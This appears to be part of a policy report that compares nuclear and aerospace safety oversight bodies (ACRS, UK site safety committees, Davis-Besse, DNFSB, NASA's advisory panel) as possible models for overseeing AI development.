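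The NRC's staff and the applicant may see the draft before the full committee meets. The bylaws allow them to identify proprietary or sensitive information and correct errors of fact, but not to comment on the substance. This rule is sensible, but the two can be hard to separate. An applicant who corrects the description of a safety margin may also change how worrying the margin sounds, before the public has seen the draft. The main protection is that members still have to agree on the final text in an open meeting, unless the letter contains material that the law allows them to keep private.

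At that meeting the lead member reads the draft aloud. The others raise any major objections, and the lead member rewrites it if necessary. Then the whole committee edits the draft line by line on a screen. Members sometimes take "soft" votes on wording to avoid delays. The staff and the applicant remain available during the editing, again only to correct or supply facts. The committee acknowledges in its guidance that the process is "time consuming and arduous". Petti called it "messy sausage making" but defended it as the way members reach consensus, because they have to talk through the issues.

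In a draft of its March 2026 letter on lessons learned, recorded in an NRC transcript, the committee described itself as "an advisory committee" dating from the 1957 law. It changed this to "a statutory committee" in the final version, a more pointed phrase at a time when the administration was cutting the committee back to its statutory minimum. The committee also removed "proven" from the draft's claim that it was "proven advantageous" to submit new methods early.

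Company secrets can make it almost impossible to edit a letter in public. Petti described one letter about an application in which everything was proprietary. Members had to get up to read the text on a screen, and couldn't discuss it because the meeting was public.

### Votes, conflicts and a chairman with strong views

A quorum of the full committee is a majority of its current members. An ordinary decision needs a majority of those present, while a major decision needs a majority of all current members. The table shows how few votes can be enough to make a decision.

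| Current members | Quorum | Fewest votes for an ordinary decision | Fewest votes for a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (the legal maximum) | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 (the number present in July 2026) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 (the minimum in the NRC's new rule) | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Members who withdraw because of a conflict of interest, or are absent for some other compelling reason, are not counted in the committee's size. If two of nine members were excluded this way, four votes would carry a major decision. The bylaws don't define "major". Any member can propose that a matter is major, and the chairman rules if there is doubt. The other members can overturn the ruling, but only by the majority that a major decision needs.

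A member with a conflict may ask factual questions and correct misunderstandings, but should not join the deliberations, suggest changes to the letter or vote. Members can't take part in reviewing their own outside work, and the final letter should name anyone who withdrew. The chairman can waive the restrictions in writing after consulting the NRC's lawyers. One argument for waivers is that in a small field, the person who best understands a new fuel may well have worked on it. But a waiver also lets that person vote on advice that is supposed to be independent.

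The members elect their chairman each year by secret ballot, for at most two terms in a row, and can remove the chairman by a two-thirds vote. A chairman who strongly favours one side of a controversial item should let the vice chairman run that part of the meeting. Members vote if they disagree about whether the chairman has become too partisan, and a tie goes in the chairman's favour. The rule on partisanship covers only the debate, so it does not stop the chairman, who approves the agenda, from keeping a subject off it.

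### How a member disagrees

A member who disagrees with a letter must first try to persuade the others to change it. If that fails, the member can send added comments to the committee's staff by the Wednesday after the meeting. The staff circulate the comments so that other members can endorse them, then attach them to the letter. The NRC and the public receive the disagreement along with the advice.

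Members also use added comments to expand on a point. Robert Martin supported the conclusions of the letter on lessons learned but attached comments about very unlikely accidents. Some applicants included these accidents in their risk calculations and later dropped them because they fell below a fixed frequency. Martin thought applicants should decide at the start which events to leave out and explain why. The committee stated in its letter that the comments were his alone and that the members had not endorsed them.

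Members can add comments only to a letter that the committee writes. If the committee decides not to write one, a member who still sees a safety problem can only send personal views, and should tell the chairman and the executive director. A member who disagrees with what a letter says is therefore in a much stronger position than one who wanted a letter that the committee declined to write. This difference matters more now that the committee is screening out more subjects.

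### The Clinch River letter and the NRC's answer

Nobody attached comments to the Clinch River letter of June 20, 2026. ACRS reached five conclusions:

1. The design and its preliminary safety analysis were complete enough for a construction permit.
2. GE Vernova Hitachi's Safety Strategy, which organises a plant's protection into successive layers, was a useful way to show that the reactor could keep performing its basic safety functions.
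3. The strategy still had to be reconciled with the NRC's existing rules in good time, and the staff should record what they learned for future applications.
4. TVA would have to settle several important matters before or during the reactor's first operation. They included whether natural circulation stays stable at startup and low power, whether the isolation condenser and its interlocks work as intended, and what happens in accidents more severe than those the plant is designed for.
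5. The committee's review supported issuing the permit.

The fourth conclusion resembles the AEC's conditional permit for the Fermi reactor. This time, however, the advisers thought they had enough information to support construction, and their list of unresolved issues is public. But if the startup tests go badly, TVA will still have a finished reactor and a strong interest in a lenient decision.

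According to the committee's guidance, the NRC formally responds to each letter unless the members say they don't need a reply. Here they said they didn't need one, so the NRC's answer came as a recommendation on the permit. *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation*, from the American Nuclear Society, reports that the NRC's staff recommended issuing the permit. The staff found reasonable assurance that the final design would have an adequate margin of safety and that TVA could build the plant in line with the law and the NRC's rules.

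The staff and the committee agreed on the main question, so a formal reply would have added little. But the committee had also asked the staff to record lessons for later applications, and without a reply an outsider can't easily tell whether the staff accepted the suggestion. The staff and the committee keep track of unsettled matters mostly internally. Halnon believed that the NRC's staff now keep a database of what applicants have promised for the operating licence. He said the committee will begin its next review by rereading its letter, because a different member will probably be working on that review.

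The NRC formally replies to some of the committee's letters. NRC's *ACRS 2025 Letter Reports* (2025) listed eleven letters by mid-November, with reply dates beside two of them. Those two letters, one about safety research and the other about the design criteria for Terrestrial Energy's molten salt reactor, each received a reply after 50 days. The other nine had no reply date, but the newest was a day old and the committee may have waived some replies, so the blanks do not prove that the NRC ignored them.

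The NRC's staff sometimes reject the committee's view. Petti told the commissioners about a company, which he didn't name, that wanted to depart from the accepted safety criteria for its technology. The committee objected that this might be reasonable for a proven design but not for the first of its kind. "The staff didn't agree with us", Petti said, though he added that they could still refuse the company later. This is a small piece of evidence against the claim by one of Emche and colleagues' interviewees that the staff usually defer to the committee.

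### What the public can see

Full committee meetings are open except when members discuss material that the law protects. Subcommittees are exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but the NRC opens most of their meetings anyway. The NRC's July 2025 notice, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS); ACRS Procedures for Meetings*, provides for at least ten days' warning of meetings on the agency's website and a chance for the public to comment after the main business. Members may close a session to discuss company secrets, classified information or personnel matters.

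The NRC revised these procedures to fit an executive order on White House review of agencies' regulatory actions. The procedures allow committee members to meet the NRC's staff without public notice to discuss material such as unpublished draft rules. The committee calls these meetings "engagements". A federal officer must attend them, as with all other meetings.

Members have made good use of engagements. A spring 2026 committee report posted on the NRC website mentions one on March 26 about draft rules. In a July letter on proposed licensing rules, ACRS acknowledged "a number of closed Subcommittee Engagements" over the previous six months. Halnon said that a 30- or 45-minute conversation often replaces a formal meeting that people would have had to prepare for and travel to.

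Closed talks are convenient, and officials probably speak more freely about a draft when nobody is quoting them. But a reader of the July letter can learn only that the talks took place, not what the members objected to or what the staff changed as a result. The most interesting disagreement may be over by the time the full committee meets in public. This is less of a problem for reactor applications, because the main exchanges with the applicant still take place at public meetings.

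### How many letters the committee can write

The bylaws provide for a full committee meeting every month except January and August, or about ten a year. In its 2024 guidance, ACRS put its usual output at two to four letters a meeting, or 20 to 40 a year. At 200 to 350 lines a letter, members would edit 400 to 1,400 lines at each meeting.

The committee has recently written far fewer letters. It had written eleven by mid-November 2025, little more than one a meeting if that year followed the same calendar, and the May 2026 guidance no longer gives a figure. Some of the drop is deliberate. In their June slides, Halnon and colleagues listed three letters from early 2025, on a licence renewal, a technical guide and the NRC's research, as work from before the executive order. Halnon said the committee probably wouldn't take on such subjects now. He also warned the commissioners not to attribute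 the drop entirely to efficiency, because the committee had finished several large reviews in earlier years.

The estimate of 20 to 40 is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how many letters the committee can draft. It gives little indication of how many reactors the committee could review, because a letter on a technical guide counts the same as one on a whole plant. The first NuScale design took up 20 days of full committee meetings, a full year's worth at ten two-day meetings a year. Kemmerer needed only six days, and the committee could fit in many more reviews of that length, but members also have to read the applications, and the NRC employs them for only a limited number of days. Halnon told the commissioners that members could be flexible at present because there were few applications. On handling many more, he said, "we'll have to figure that out when we get to it".

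## Safety committees inside nuclear operating companies

A company that runs a reactor also reviews its own safety decisions. In Britain the site licence requires it to have a committee to do this, and the regulator approves the committee's terms, can reject its members and receives its minutes. The arrangement is looser in the United States, where companies usually have one committee at the plant and another at company level. These committees advise the business that earns money from the plant, while the NRC's reactor safety committee advises the regulator. This makes the company committees the closest older equivalent of a safety committee inside an AI company.

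### What Licence Condition 13 requires

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, and each licence carries 36 standard conditions. Licence Condition 13 requires the company to set up at least one nuclear safety committee. ONR reissued its guidance for inspectors in March 2026. The numbers in the condition's text are the same in ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* as in its *Licence condition handbook* (2017).

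| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Membership | At least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the company's operation |
| Attendance | At least five members at each meeting, including at least one independent member |
| Appointments | The company sends ONR each member's qualifications, current posts and experience; ONR can have a member removed |
| Terms of reference | ONR approves them before the company forms the committee, and approves any later change |
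| Records | A full and accurate record of each meeting goes to ONR within 14 days |
| Papers | ONR can ask for copies of anything the committee considered |
| Rejected advice | If the company intends to reject any part of the committee's advice, it tells ONR as soon as practicable and gives its reasons |

Some matters go to the committee automatically because other licence conditions, or the company's procedures under them, require it. ONR expects these to include the most safety-significant changes to a plant. ONR can also require the company to refer a particular document, such as the site's emergency plan, or any matter that affects safety on or off the site. The company can refer anything else it chooses. ONR says companies should list all the relevant subjects themselves, so that it rarely has to use its power to require referrals.

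A British company therefore can't keep a subject away from its committee if the regulator, ONR, wants it there, although ONR has to know about the subject first. But the company has some control over how the committee treats a paper, because it marks each one as for advice or for information. Members don't give advice on information papers, though they may suggest points for the author to consider. A company could avoid awkward advice by mislabelling a paper. ONR partly addresses this in its guidance by asking for regular independent reviews of how the company chooses the labels.

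The committee can give advice only at a properly constituted meeting, so an executive can't consult just the sympathetic members and present their opinion as the committee's. For urgent safety proposals, which usually follow an incident, the company may instead use a faster procedure that the committee has considered and ONR has approved. ONR expects the company to consult as many members as practicable, including an independent member if possible, and then to take the proposal to a full meeting at the earliest opportunity. The company must not use the procedure for operational or commercial convenience. An AI company racing a competitor to release a model would probably find that restriction the hardest to follow.

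### Advice that the company can reject

ONR doesn't want a committee to "agree, endorse or approve" anything, because that could undermine the committee's advisory role. Members can still advise that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend that the company reject it, but executives make the decision and the company's board oversees them. The IAEA requires regulators to divide responsibility in the same way.

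When executives reject the committee's advice, they must record their reasons in the minutes of the board or management meeting and share them with the committee's chair, who passes them on to the members. They must also explain the decision to ONR. This duty begins when the company *intends* to reject the advice, so ONR should usually hear before the company acts. The American reactor safety committee's advice is not backed by any requirement as strong as these.

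The duty applies only to advice, which ONR defines narrowly. A comment counts as advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety, now or later, or breach the licence. Anything else is a "point", which a company can reject without telling anyone. Some such limit is sensible, since companies would otherwise have to notify ONR whenever they rejected a minor comment. But in borderline cases, whether ONR gets an explanation depends on whether the minutes record the comment as advice or as a point. The main safeguard is that ONR receives the minutes anyway and can send an inspector to watch a meeting.

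The guidance gives no figures for how often companies reject advice. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because a low rejection rate could mean that executives listen to their committees or that the committees avoid saying anything executives might reject.

### The independent member

ONR's test of independence is mostly financial. A member isn't independent if they benefit from the company in any way other than their committee fees, which excludes the company's employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Someone whose firm works for the company may qualify, but only if effective barriers inside the firm separate them from that work. A retired employee of the company can sit on the committee but can't be its only independent member.

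The minimum is still low. A committee of seven may include six employees, and a meeting of five may include four. The condition doesn't mention voting, so one outsider cannot formally block anything, but can object in front of colleagues and have the objection recorded. ONR's inspectors look for a chair who records differences of professional opinion, and ONR will receive the minutes within a fortnight.

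If no independent member attends, the meeting doesn't count and the committee can't advise. Internal members may send deputies, but the deputies don't count towards the five.

ONR also wants the committee to look beyond individual safety submissions, and suggests topics such as staffing levels, outsourcing, the effects of reorganisation and the company's safety culture. A good committee could be most useful on these subjects, but its internal members could also find them the most uncomfortable, since they may have to criticise decisions by the people who appointed them. ONR acknowledges limits to what it can inspect, and warns that a company can comply with the condition without having an effective committee.

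### The American pattern

American companies usually divide safety review between two committees. At the plant, managers from departments such as operations, maintenance, engineering and radiation protection review changes to equipment and procedures and advise the plant manager. They meet often because decisions at the plant can't wait long. A separate company-level board, which may include outsiders, meets less often. It examines the plant committee's work, follows up on audits and reports to a senior executive. Its rules generally limit how many quorum members may have line responsibility, meaning a direct part in running the plant.

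The United States has no single rule like Licence Condition 13. Plants used to set out the details of their committees in their technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets operating limits. The NRC later let companies move much of this material into their quality assurance programmes, which they can revise without prior approval as long as they don't reduce their commitments. This spares the NRC from amending a licence whenever a company renames a committee. It also gives American companies more freedom to rearrange their reviewers than British companies, which need ONR's approval for any change to the committee's terms.

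### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, workers were repairing a tube that passes through the steel lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped to one side. Next to it they found a cavity that went through all 6.63 inches of the lid's carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, had been containing it. Congress's auditor, GAO (2004), called this the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

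The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* explains how the hole formed. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water leaked through a crack in the tube and turned to steam, leaving the acid behind. Staff at FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the plant, believed the hot lid would keep these deposits dry and therefore fairly harmless. But tests had shown that wet boric acid could corrode steel at about four inches a year.

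There were many signs of a leak. Boric acid clogged the air coolers in the reactor building so badly that staff cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. The company mostly blamed a recent change to some pipes. When it reversed the change, the leak slowed but stayed above its normal level. In 2000 an engineer recorded red and brown deposits, a sign of corroding steel, and recommended a detailed inspection. The task force found no evidence that anyone checked the centre of the lid for corrosion after cleaning it.

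### What the internal reviewers did

Several groups inside the company had an opportunity to find the problem.

| Reviewer | What came before it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups that chose work for each shutdown | A proposal to cut access openings in the structure around the lid | Put off the work at least 11 times after 1994 |
| Independent safety engineering group | The response to the leak in 1999, and whether the openings could wait | Called the response appropriate, with some criticisms; agreed to the delay |
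| Quality assurance auditors | The cleaning of the lid in 2000 | Praised it as "aggressive" |
| Company nuclear review board | The clogged air coolers, in 2001 | Pointed to an active leak, which the staff already knew about |

The access openings would have let people inspect and clean the lid properly. Without them, staff had to reach through small drain holes with a putty knife and a vacuum cleaner on poles. The company first proposed the openings in 1990, cancelled them in 1992 because it thought cameras would be good enough, and revived the idea in 1994. It then justified each delay by saying that safety didn't require the work. The task force thought the main reason was cost.

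At a public meeting in August 2002, a company investigator described how the safety engineering group (ISEG) had dealt with one of these delays (transcript in NRC, 2002). The engineers seemed uneasy and asked whether the plant could do the work sooner, then agreed that it could wait. The NRC official in the chair said, "So even ISEG had a production focus." The plant had disbanded the group in 2000 and given its work to the quality assurance department.

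That department's auditors judged the cleaning from a written report, without looking at the lid, the cleaning work or the videotapes. Workers had taken the cleaning equipment away after one day, without consulting the engineer in charge, and moved the lid back on schedule with acid still on it. If the auditors had watched the tapes, they would have seen how hard the lid was to inspect and clean.

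The review board came closest to asking the right questions. It had identified a leak, but it also needed to ask where the water was coming from and whether anyone had seen the steel under the deposits. According to the NRC's task force, outside reviews of the plant never put the symptoms together. The board also had little opportunity to see the lid for itself. A shutdown is when people can examine the lid, but companies didn't usually bring board members to a plant then because everyone was "too busy with outage", Lew Myers, the company's chief operating officer, told the August meeting. He said the board did meet routinely.

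Everyone in the table relied at least partly on someone else's account. The auditors trusted the engineers' report, the managers could cite the auditors, and the board learned what the staff already knew. The people doing the original work were also overstretched. The engineering staff fell from 218 to 123 between 1991 and 2001. Engineers told the task force that people who reported a problem were often given the job of fixing it, which discouraged reporting.

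### What changed afterwards

FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), a set of slides for the August meeting, lists four groups of causes: management oversight, the system for correcting problems, technical rigour and compliance with the plant's own programmes. The company also had an outsider, Darrell Eisenhut, assess the review board. Myers said that the company would probably change the board and was considering bringing members in during shutdowns to see how the plant carried out programmes such as its boric acid inspections. He doubted that many other companies did this.

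The company set up a new board to check engineering documents, like those at its two other plants. It also created a panel of industry experts, with a member from the local community, to oversee the restart. Myers said the company wouldn't ask to start the reactor until the panel was comfortable. The panel therefore had something close to a veto over that one decision, but only because Myers chose to give it one.

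The NRC observed much of this work, and its questions led to improvements. Before the plant could restart, managers had to rate its safety culture on a long list of attributes, and at first they simply averaged the scores. The NRC (2004) explained in its inspection report that averaging could have hidden a serious problem among minor ones and led to a mistaken recommendation to restart. The company changed its method after discussions with the inspectors. The inspectors thought the company's reforms had helped overall, but they refused to close that item on the restart checklist because a staff survey in November 2003 had produced more negative answers in several important departments than one in March.

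The NRC also fined the company more than $5 million, according to the agency's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. In a leaked document reported by Ideastream Public Media (2002), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, warned that other companies might also be putting production ahead of safety.

### Would the British rules have caught it?

Licence Condition 13 would probably not have been enough by itself. The duty to report rejected advice applies only when a committee gives advice that the company doesn't want. At Davis-Besse, the safety engineers agreed to the delay and the auditors praised the cleaning, so the company would have had nothing to report.

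The nearest thing to rejected advice came in 1999, when the quality assurance department told senior managers that their investigations into the causes of problems were poor and that the same faults kept returning. "As a senior team we didn't do much with that," Myers admitted. ONR's guidance would deal with this better than the licence condition alone, because ONR expects a company to record what it did about each piece of advice and to summarise the results every year. However, this applies to advice from the nuclear safety committee, so someone would have had to take the department's warning to the committee first.

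Sending the review board's 2001 minutes to the regulator might not have helped much either, because they would have reported a leak that the NRC had known about since at least 1998. The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew about it, and regional staff had often discussed it at their daily meetings over about three years. In spring 2000 the senior inspector at the site learned that there was boric acid on the lid, but he did not tell his supervisor or follow it up. NRC officials regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and were busy with plants that seemed worse.

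The British rules would have offered a better chance earlier. If the proposal for access openings had gone to a committee with an independent member, that member could have asked why the plant kept postponing it and had the question recorded in minutes that the regulator would read. But the company might not have referred the proposal at all, because it had already decided that safety didn't require the work.

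### Can insiders stop their employer?

The usual objection to these committees is that people rarely stop the company that pays them. Davis-Besse supports this objection, because the safety engineers there had doubts but raised them as a question and accepted the answer. This did not require anyone to be dishonest, and an employee can do it many times in a career without feeling that they have failed to speak up.

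The counterargument is that insiders know things that outsiders would take months to learn. Davis-Besse also supports this. In May 2001, ten months before workers found the hole, one of the plant's engineers gave a talk at an industry workshop about an earlier case of corrosion at the plant. His list of lessons included the failure to recognise that red or brown deposits meant serious damage, and his last slide read, "May your boric acid always be white!" So somebody inside the company understood the warning sign, but the reviewers never connected it with the red deposits on the lid. A committee of only outsiders might not have known whom to ask.

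This is a good argument for having insiders on a committee, but it does little to justify letting them fill it. The British minimum of one independent member in seven seems too low, particularly for a company whose executives are in a hurry. Two or three would be harder to outnumber, and the committee could still meet if one were absent.

The reporting rules also help insiders who object. A British company must send ONR a full record of the committee's meetings, so a manager gains less by persuading an employee who objected there to keep quiet afterwards. But the rules may also discourage open objection, because members may settle their real disagreements before the meeting to keep them out of the minutes. The public evidence doesn't show which happens more often. It is also biased towards failure, because Davis-Besse produced hundreds of pages of investigation, while a committee that talks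 its company out of a bad idea may leave only a line in unpublished minutes.

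## Boards that watch agencies running their own hazards: US defense nuclear sites and NASA

In Britain, a nuclear company that rejects its safety committee's advice has to explain the decision to a separate regulator. The US Department of Energy has no such regulator for nuclear safety at its nuclear weapons sites, because it sets the safety rules there as well as running the work. NASA is in a similar position when it designs a mission, writes the safety standards for it and decides whether to launch. A government AI project would probably have no separate regulator either, and an AI company already has none wherever no law covers its models.

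Congress gave each agency an outside body of safety advisers. The Energy Department's board can require the Energy Secretary to publicly accept or reject a specific recommendation by a deadline. NASA's panel can publish its opinion, but no law requires NASA to respond.

### How the Energy Department's board gets an answer

During the Cold War, the government kept outsiders from overseeing nuclear weapons production, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 as people grew more worried about how well the Department of Energy protected workers and the public, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, which Sosson (2026) presented for the department. DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016) describes the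 Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the sites and directs the board to advise the Secretary in both roles.

The board can investigate an accident or a risky practice. Under the U.S. Code, it must find out what happened, whether the department is following its own safety standards and whether the problem is connected to problems elsewhere. If the board thinks a change is needed, it can issue a formal recommendation, which starts the process below. The deadlines are from the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023).

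| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Send a draft, with findings and data | Board | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Comment on the draft (optional) | Secretary | 30 days; the board may allow more |
| Publish the final recommendation | Board | "Promptly" after the Secretary receives it |
| Accept or reject it, in whole or in part | Secretary | 45 days after publication; the board may allow up to 45 more |
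| If the Secretary rejects any of it, reaffirm or revise it | Board | None |
| Make a final decision and publish the reasons | Secretary | 30 days after hearing from the board |
| Send a plan for carrying out whatever the Secretary accepted | Secretary | 90 days after publishing the final decision; 45 more after explaining the delay to Congress |
| Finish the work | Secretary | One year after sending the plan, or report the delay to Congress |

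The public can comment for 30 days on the recommendation and for another 30 on the Secretary's response. If the Secretary accepts everything and nobody asks for extra time, the deadlines allow about five and a half months from the draft to the plan.

Congress added the draft stage in 2013, which lets the Secretary correct mistakes but also argue for a milder recommendation before the public has seen the original. The Secretary may comment on anything in the draft, whereas the reactor safety committee lets applicants correct only the facts in its drafts. But the board must publish the Secretary's related correspondence with the final version, so outsiders should be able to see what the department objected to.

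After rejecting a recommendation, the Secretary must send the reasons for the final decision to six congressional committees. This makes it hard to acknowledge the board's advice and then do nothing. Even after accepting a recommendation, the Secretary can decide that carrying it out is impracticable because of the budget or would interfere with the required supply of nuclear weapons, but must report that decision to the President and Congress.

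If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the President. The Secretary gives the President an opinion, and the President decides. The law therefore gives the most urgent decisions to the President instead of the Secretary, who runs the sites and reports to the President.

### Six years at Pantex

Workers at the Pantex Plant in Texas assemble, refurbish and take apart nuclear weapons. In 2019 the board issued Recommendation 2019-1, which asked the department to fix what the board regarded as safety defects there. That September, ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019) reported that the board was pressing for a formal answer by the end of the month. The department's duty to respond gave the board something specific to demand, but the board still had to press for an answer.

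The board closed the recommendation in 2025 because of the improvements the department had made, although some problems remained with work on the B61 bomb, according to DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). Closing it was a sensible way to recognise progress, but it also moved the remaining problems out of the process with the strictest deadlines. The whole episode had taken about six years, while the legal target is one year after the plan.

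Two other recommendations were resolved less cleanly. The department rejected Recommendation 2019-2, which concerned the buildings at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The board still told the department in 2023 to report every year on its progress in protecting nearby workers from accidents such as a fire after an earthquake. The department missed the report due in April 2026.

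Recommendation 2020-1 concerned the department's nuclear safety rules in general. Department of Energy (2021) published the Secretary's final decision on it under the part of the law that covers rejections. The Secretary must eventually have accepted some of it, because the department owed the board work under an implementation plan, and some of that work was still outstanding in July 2026.

Much of the board's work never becomes a recommendation. At Pantex, for example, it found cast iron fittings in new sprinkler systems for two of the rooms where people work on nuclear explosives. Cast iron tends to break in an earthquake. The board had found a similar problem at Los Alamos in 2016, so in April 2024 it advised the department to warn all its sites. The board can give this sort of advice only if it and its staff can see what is happening at several sites, which is why access has caused the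 worst disputes.

### The dispute over access

In May 2018 the department ordered sharp limits on the board's contact with department contractors, who do most of the work at the sites. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* describes a hearing at which the deputy energy secretary tried and failed to reassure the board.

Congress sided with the board in December 2019, changing its legal right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category the department gives a building. In 2021 Congress told the two agencies to write down how they would work together, and they signed an agreement the next year. For a while this seemed to settle the matter. On July 1, 2025, the board told Congress that the department had not denied any of its written requests in the previous six months (DNFSB, 2025).

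A year later, DNFSB (2026) told Congress it was facing the worst access problems in its history. It listed eight explicit denials in the first half of 2026, and the department had left many other requests unanswered. Some of the eight are listed below, where NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

| What the board wanted | The reason it was given |
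|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | The call is only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Weekly reports from the Y-12 plant in Tennessee | They contain "deliberative or pre-decisional" information |
| The technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | They are for internal use |
| Schedules for certain plutonium experiments in Nevada | They go beyond the board's mission |

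Several of these refusals followed a memo that two senior officials signed on March 10. In a letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2026) objected to the memo's claim that the department can refuse access when it thinks a subject is outside the board's jurisdiction. The law entitles the board to access whatever "the Board considers necessary". According to the board, the Secretary can deny access only to individuals who lack a security clearance or don't need the information for their duties.

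The department's concern about some of this is reasonable. Congress limited the board to defense nuclear facilities, and some of the meetings also cover other buildings. Officials may also plan less candidly when an overseer is listening. But the 2019 law forbids the board to publish deliberative information that the department gives it. That rule would be odd if Congress had meant the department to withhold such information.

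The jurisdiction argument is harder to accept when the department uses it to stop a safety review. The board's staff were reviewing electrical testers at Pantex, which could be dangerous if they sent stray current into a nuclear explosive. The staff had requested 33 documents and held two meetings when NNSA paused its cooperation to consider whether the board had the authority to do the review. In July the board said it had been unable to complete the review. Most of the public evidence comes from the board's own letters, so it may make the department look worse than a full account would. But the letters quote the department's reasons, and accepting those reasons would let the department choose much of what the board sees.

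The board also did not have drafts of the safety rules that the department was rewriting. In August 2026 the department announced "Project Velocity", which revised 46 of its directives and cancelled four. The department says the aim is to judge contractors on performance instead of procedure. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), members of Congress asked the department's inspector general to check whether the changes weaken safety protections and who influenced them. If the board had seen the drafts, it could have given its opinion on such questions beforehand.

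The access dispute was still going on November 23, when Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board lacked full access to the Nevada site.

### One member out of five

The board should have five members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and it needs three for a quorum. It hasn't had all five since before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). It lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers left that October when his term ended. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that this left only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, was still criticizing the White House for not nominating enough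 people to fill the seats.

Board members used to be able to stay after their terms ended until a successor arrived. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) points out that the defense authorisation act for 2020 stopped this in most cases. The change made it easier for the board to run out of members, although the same act strengthened the board's rights by giving it "prompt and unfettered access".

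GAO warned that a board without a quorum for a year could offer little more than nonbinding advice, according to The Spokesman-Review. The board's formal recommendations were also nonbinding, but they required the Secretary to respond. If the board can't issue a recommendation, nothing triggers the timetable for the Secretary's responses, reasons and plans.

Summers had tried to limit the damage by delegating some powers to senior staff before he left. According to ExchangeMonitor, these included the power to require reports from the department. But some department officials cited the lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer certain requests. The board replied that the department must cooperate with or without a quorum. That seems right, since the department's duty to give the board access doesn't obviously depend on how many members the board has. By July, the Secretary had not answered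 the letter making this argument.

The President can therefore weaken the board by leaving seats empty, without rejecting any of its recommendations. This can happen without any plan to undermine safety, because appointments to a small technical board are easy to put off and the department under review loses nothing by the delay.

### NASA's panel

NASA's advisers have fewer powers. On January 27, 1967, a fire inside the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel. That August, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel through a statute worded much like the reactor safety committee's. The panel "shall review" safety studies and operations plans referred to it, and advise on hazards and safety standards.

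NASA's Administrator appoints up to nine members for six-year terms, and up to four can be NASA employees. The panel usually meets four times a year, partly in public, and visits NASA centres and contractors. Its annual report now goes to Congress as well as to the Administrator. NASA customarily replies to the panel's recommendations, but the statute sets no deadline and doesn't require NASA to explain a rejection.

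In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about the safety of the space shuttle. He was concerned that tight budgets and postponed upgrades were using up the safety margin, and that nobody would know when it was gone, though he wasn't predicting a disaster on the next flight. The shuttle Columbia broke up the following February, killing its crew of seven. Two days later the New York Times reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members after the panel warned about shuttle safety. NASA denied trying to silence them.

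In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the panel had little influence on NASA. Some senators also criticised the panel. All nine members resigned in September, and the Administrator appointed a new panel that autumn.

It would be unfair to blame the panel for the accident, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged Columbia's wing and Blomberg's warning was about budgets and ageing equipment in general. But general warnings are easy to acknowledge and ignore. The Energy Department's board has to make recommendations specific enough for the Secretary to accept or reject. Under the same rule in 2002, NASA might well have rejected a request for expensive upgrades, but Congress would have had the Administrator's reasons in writing before the accident.

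More recently the panel has asked who at NASA is responsible for accepting risk. In its report for 2014, it called for formal procedures with clear accountability to replace ad hoc ones. Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, had separate managers for its rocket, capsule and ground equipment, and in its report for 2021 the panel recommended one programme manager with authority over all of it. In August 2022 Congress ordered NASA to set up a single office for its Moon and Mars work. NASA opened the office in March 2023, and the panel welcomed it.

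NASA's panel did about as well as a body without formal powers can expect to do. It made a specific recommendation, published it and got the attention of Congress, which could give NASA an order. The panel's influence depends heavily on that attention and on members whose reputations make them hard to dismiss. The Energy Department's board is supposed to depend less on Congress, because the Secretary must answer it whether or not Congress is interested. But with one member left, the board now depends on Congress and publicity nearly as much as NASA's panel does.

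### Could the board be a model for a government AI project?

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make it less dangerous for the US government to take over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. She doesn't argue for such a project. One of her proposals is a board of civilian technical experts, and she suggests the Energy Department's board as a model for choosing them. That board's members must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and no more than three of the five can belong to one political party.

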